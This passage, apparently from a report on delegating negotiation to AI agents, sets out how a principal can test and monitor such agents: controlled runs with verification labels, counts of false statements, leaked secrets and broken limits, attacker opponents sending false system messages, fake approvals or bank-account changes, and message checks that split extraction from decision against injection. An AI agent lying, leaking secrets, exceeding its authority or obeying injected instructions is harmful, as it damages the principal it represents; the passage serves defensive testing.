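Human representatives often have to pass an examination before they can act for a client. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents to American brokers and financial advisers, who need licences. The researchers suggest that agents may need a similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. A principal can run its own test before such a scheme exists.

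The plan is to run the same negotiation four times, changing only which agents are labeled as having a verified refund or payment rule.

| Labelled agent | What the comparison can reveal |
|---|---|
| Neither | How the agents behave without verification |
| The firm's only | Whether the household believes the firm's unchecked claims more readily, and whether the firm's agent takes advantage of that |
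| The household's only | Whether the firm relaxes its demands, and whether the unlabelled firm invents more facts |
| Both | Whether the agents drop their guard, or reach deals that one label didn't make possible |

Everything else should stay the same, including the models, the instructions, the reservation prices and the order of moves. The tester should then swap the two sides' models and repeat the whole set. Otherwise, a difference between the firm's and the household's results might only reflect a stronger model. Stanford HAI reports that in simulated retail negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit.

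A further round should test whether the household's agent checks the refund rule or simply trusts the label. The agent should be able to inspect the rule, and in some cases the rule should be missing even though the label is present.

| Measure | How to count it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | Compare each factual statement with the facts given to the agent | A judging model may miss polite or misleading wording, so people should read a sample |
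| Leaked secrets | Search for the secret, then ask another model to guess it from the transcript | Offers alone reveal something, so compare with guesses based only on the offers |
| Broken limits | Use code to compare the final terms with the agent's written authority | The price may be within the limit while the date or quantity isn't |
| Surplus | Add up both sides' gains, counting a failed negotiation as zero, and record each side's share | A good average may hide deals that left one side worse off |

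Suppose the household pays 8,700 on average when neither agent has a label and 8,900 when only the firm's agent has one. The refund rule is the same in both conditions, so the label accounts for the extra 200. Part of that increase may be reasonable, since a refund the household trusts is worth something. To find out, the tester can ask the household's agent after each negotiation to estimate the firm's equipment cost. If the label raises that estimate, the agent assumes the attestation covers more than it does.

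The test opponents should include attackers, which can send false system messages, claim that the principal has already approved a price, or announce a change of bank account. If the agent leaks a secret number, the leak is easier to find in the transcript when the number is distinctive, such as 8,317, than when it is round. The tester should also include honest opponents with unusual but legitimate requests, because an agent that refuses everything would pass every attack test but close no deals.

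A tester needs about 200 negotiations in each condition, or 800 for one pairing of models, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false statements from 10% to 20% of negotiations. Similarly, Vaccaro and colleagues found that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were typically enough to identify the same winner consistently. Thirty trials without a violation are weak evidence of safety, because they are still consistent with an agent that breaks its limits in 9% of negotiations.

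The tester also has to check the scoring. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, from August 2026, reports a set of 30 negotiations, three of which software counted as failures. The researchers read the transcripts and found that two of the three had ended in agreement. In one, the agent had stated the agreed split but never used the word "accept". They couldn't calculate how good those two deals were because they hadn't recorded which set of values each trial used. Saving the full case with every transcript would have avoided this.

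### Checks on messages as agents send them

Tests can't cover every situation, so some checks should run during the real negotiation. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* describes a program that sits between two agents and handles each message in up to four steps:

1. It validates the message against a fixed format and the rules of the negotiation, such as whose turn it is and when the deadline falls.
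2. It rejects a message that breaks a firm rule and returns it to the sender with an error.
3. It flags a suspicious message but still delivers it, for example when an agent makes an offer that is worse for itself than its last one.
4. It logs the message and the result of the check.

The researchers tested this by having two Llama models divide 100 units each of two goods. Each model valued one good twice as much as the other, and the two models preferred different goods. The best deal gave each model all of its preferred good, for a joint value of 400. An even split of both goods produced 300, or 75% of the maximum. Each row covers 30 negotiations.

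| Model | Condition | Agreement | Average share of the maximum, when they agreed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% (about 97% after correction) | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format with checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
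| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format with checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The fixed format accounts for the rise in agreement, and the checks mainly made the results more consistent. The smaller model still did little better than an even split, since enforcing legal moves doesn't make an agent look for good ones.

Checking that bids follow the required format doesn't ensure that they are honest either. In a separate experiment, three agents bid in a second-price auction, where honest bidding pays best, and these checks ran throughout. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90, its true value, in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. The right agent won every time, so the results alone would not have shown this difference. But a rival bidding 80 would have beaten the bid of 75, and a bid of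 100 could have won the item at a loss against a rival bidding 95.

A principal can check more on its own side, because it knows its own facts. Before the firm's agent sends a message, a separate program can compare any stated cost with the accounts, search the message for the firm's reservation price, and block any promise the agent has no authority to make. These checks will still miss some problems in free text. The firm could therefore require all binding terms to appear in fixed fields, and state at the start that free text can't change them.

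Incoming messages need different handling. One model can extract the price, date and quantity from the other side's text, while a second model decides how to respond without ever seeing that text. An injected instruction can then corrupt the extracted values but can't directly reach the model that makes the decision. Useful details may be lost, such as an offer to install the pump a week earlier if the household clears the garage.

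Replacing the model can make these test results invalid, as the difference between the two Llama bidders suggests. The principal should rerun the tests whenever it updates its own agent. It may never learn that the unverifiable side has changed models, so its limits and message checks should work whatever model that side uses.
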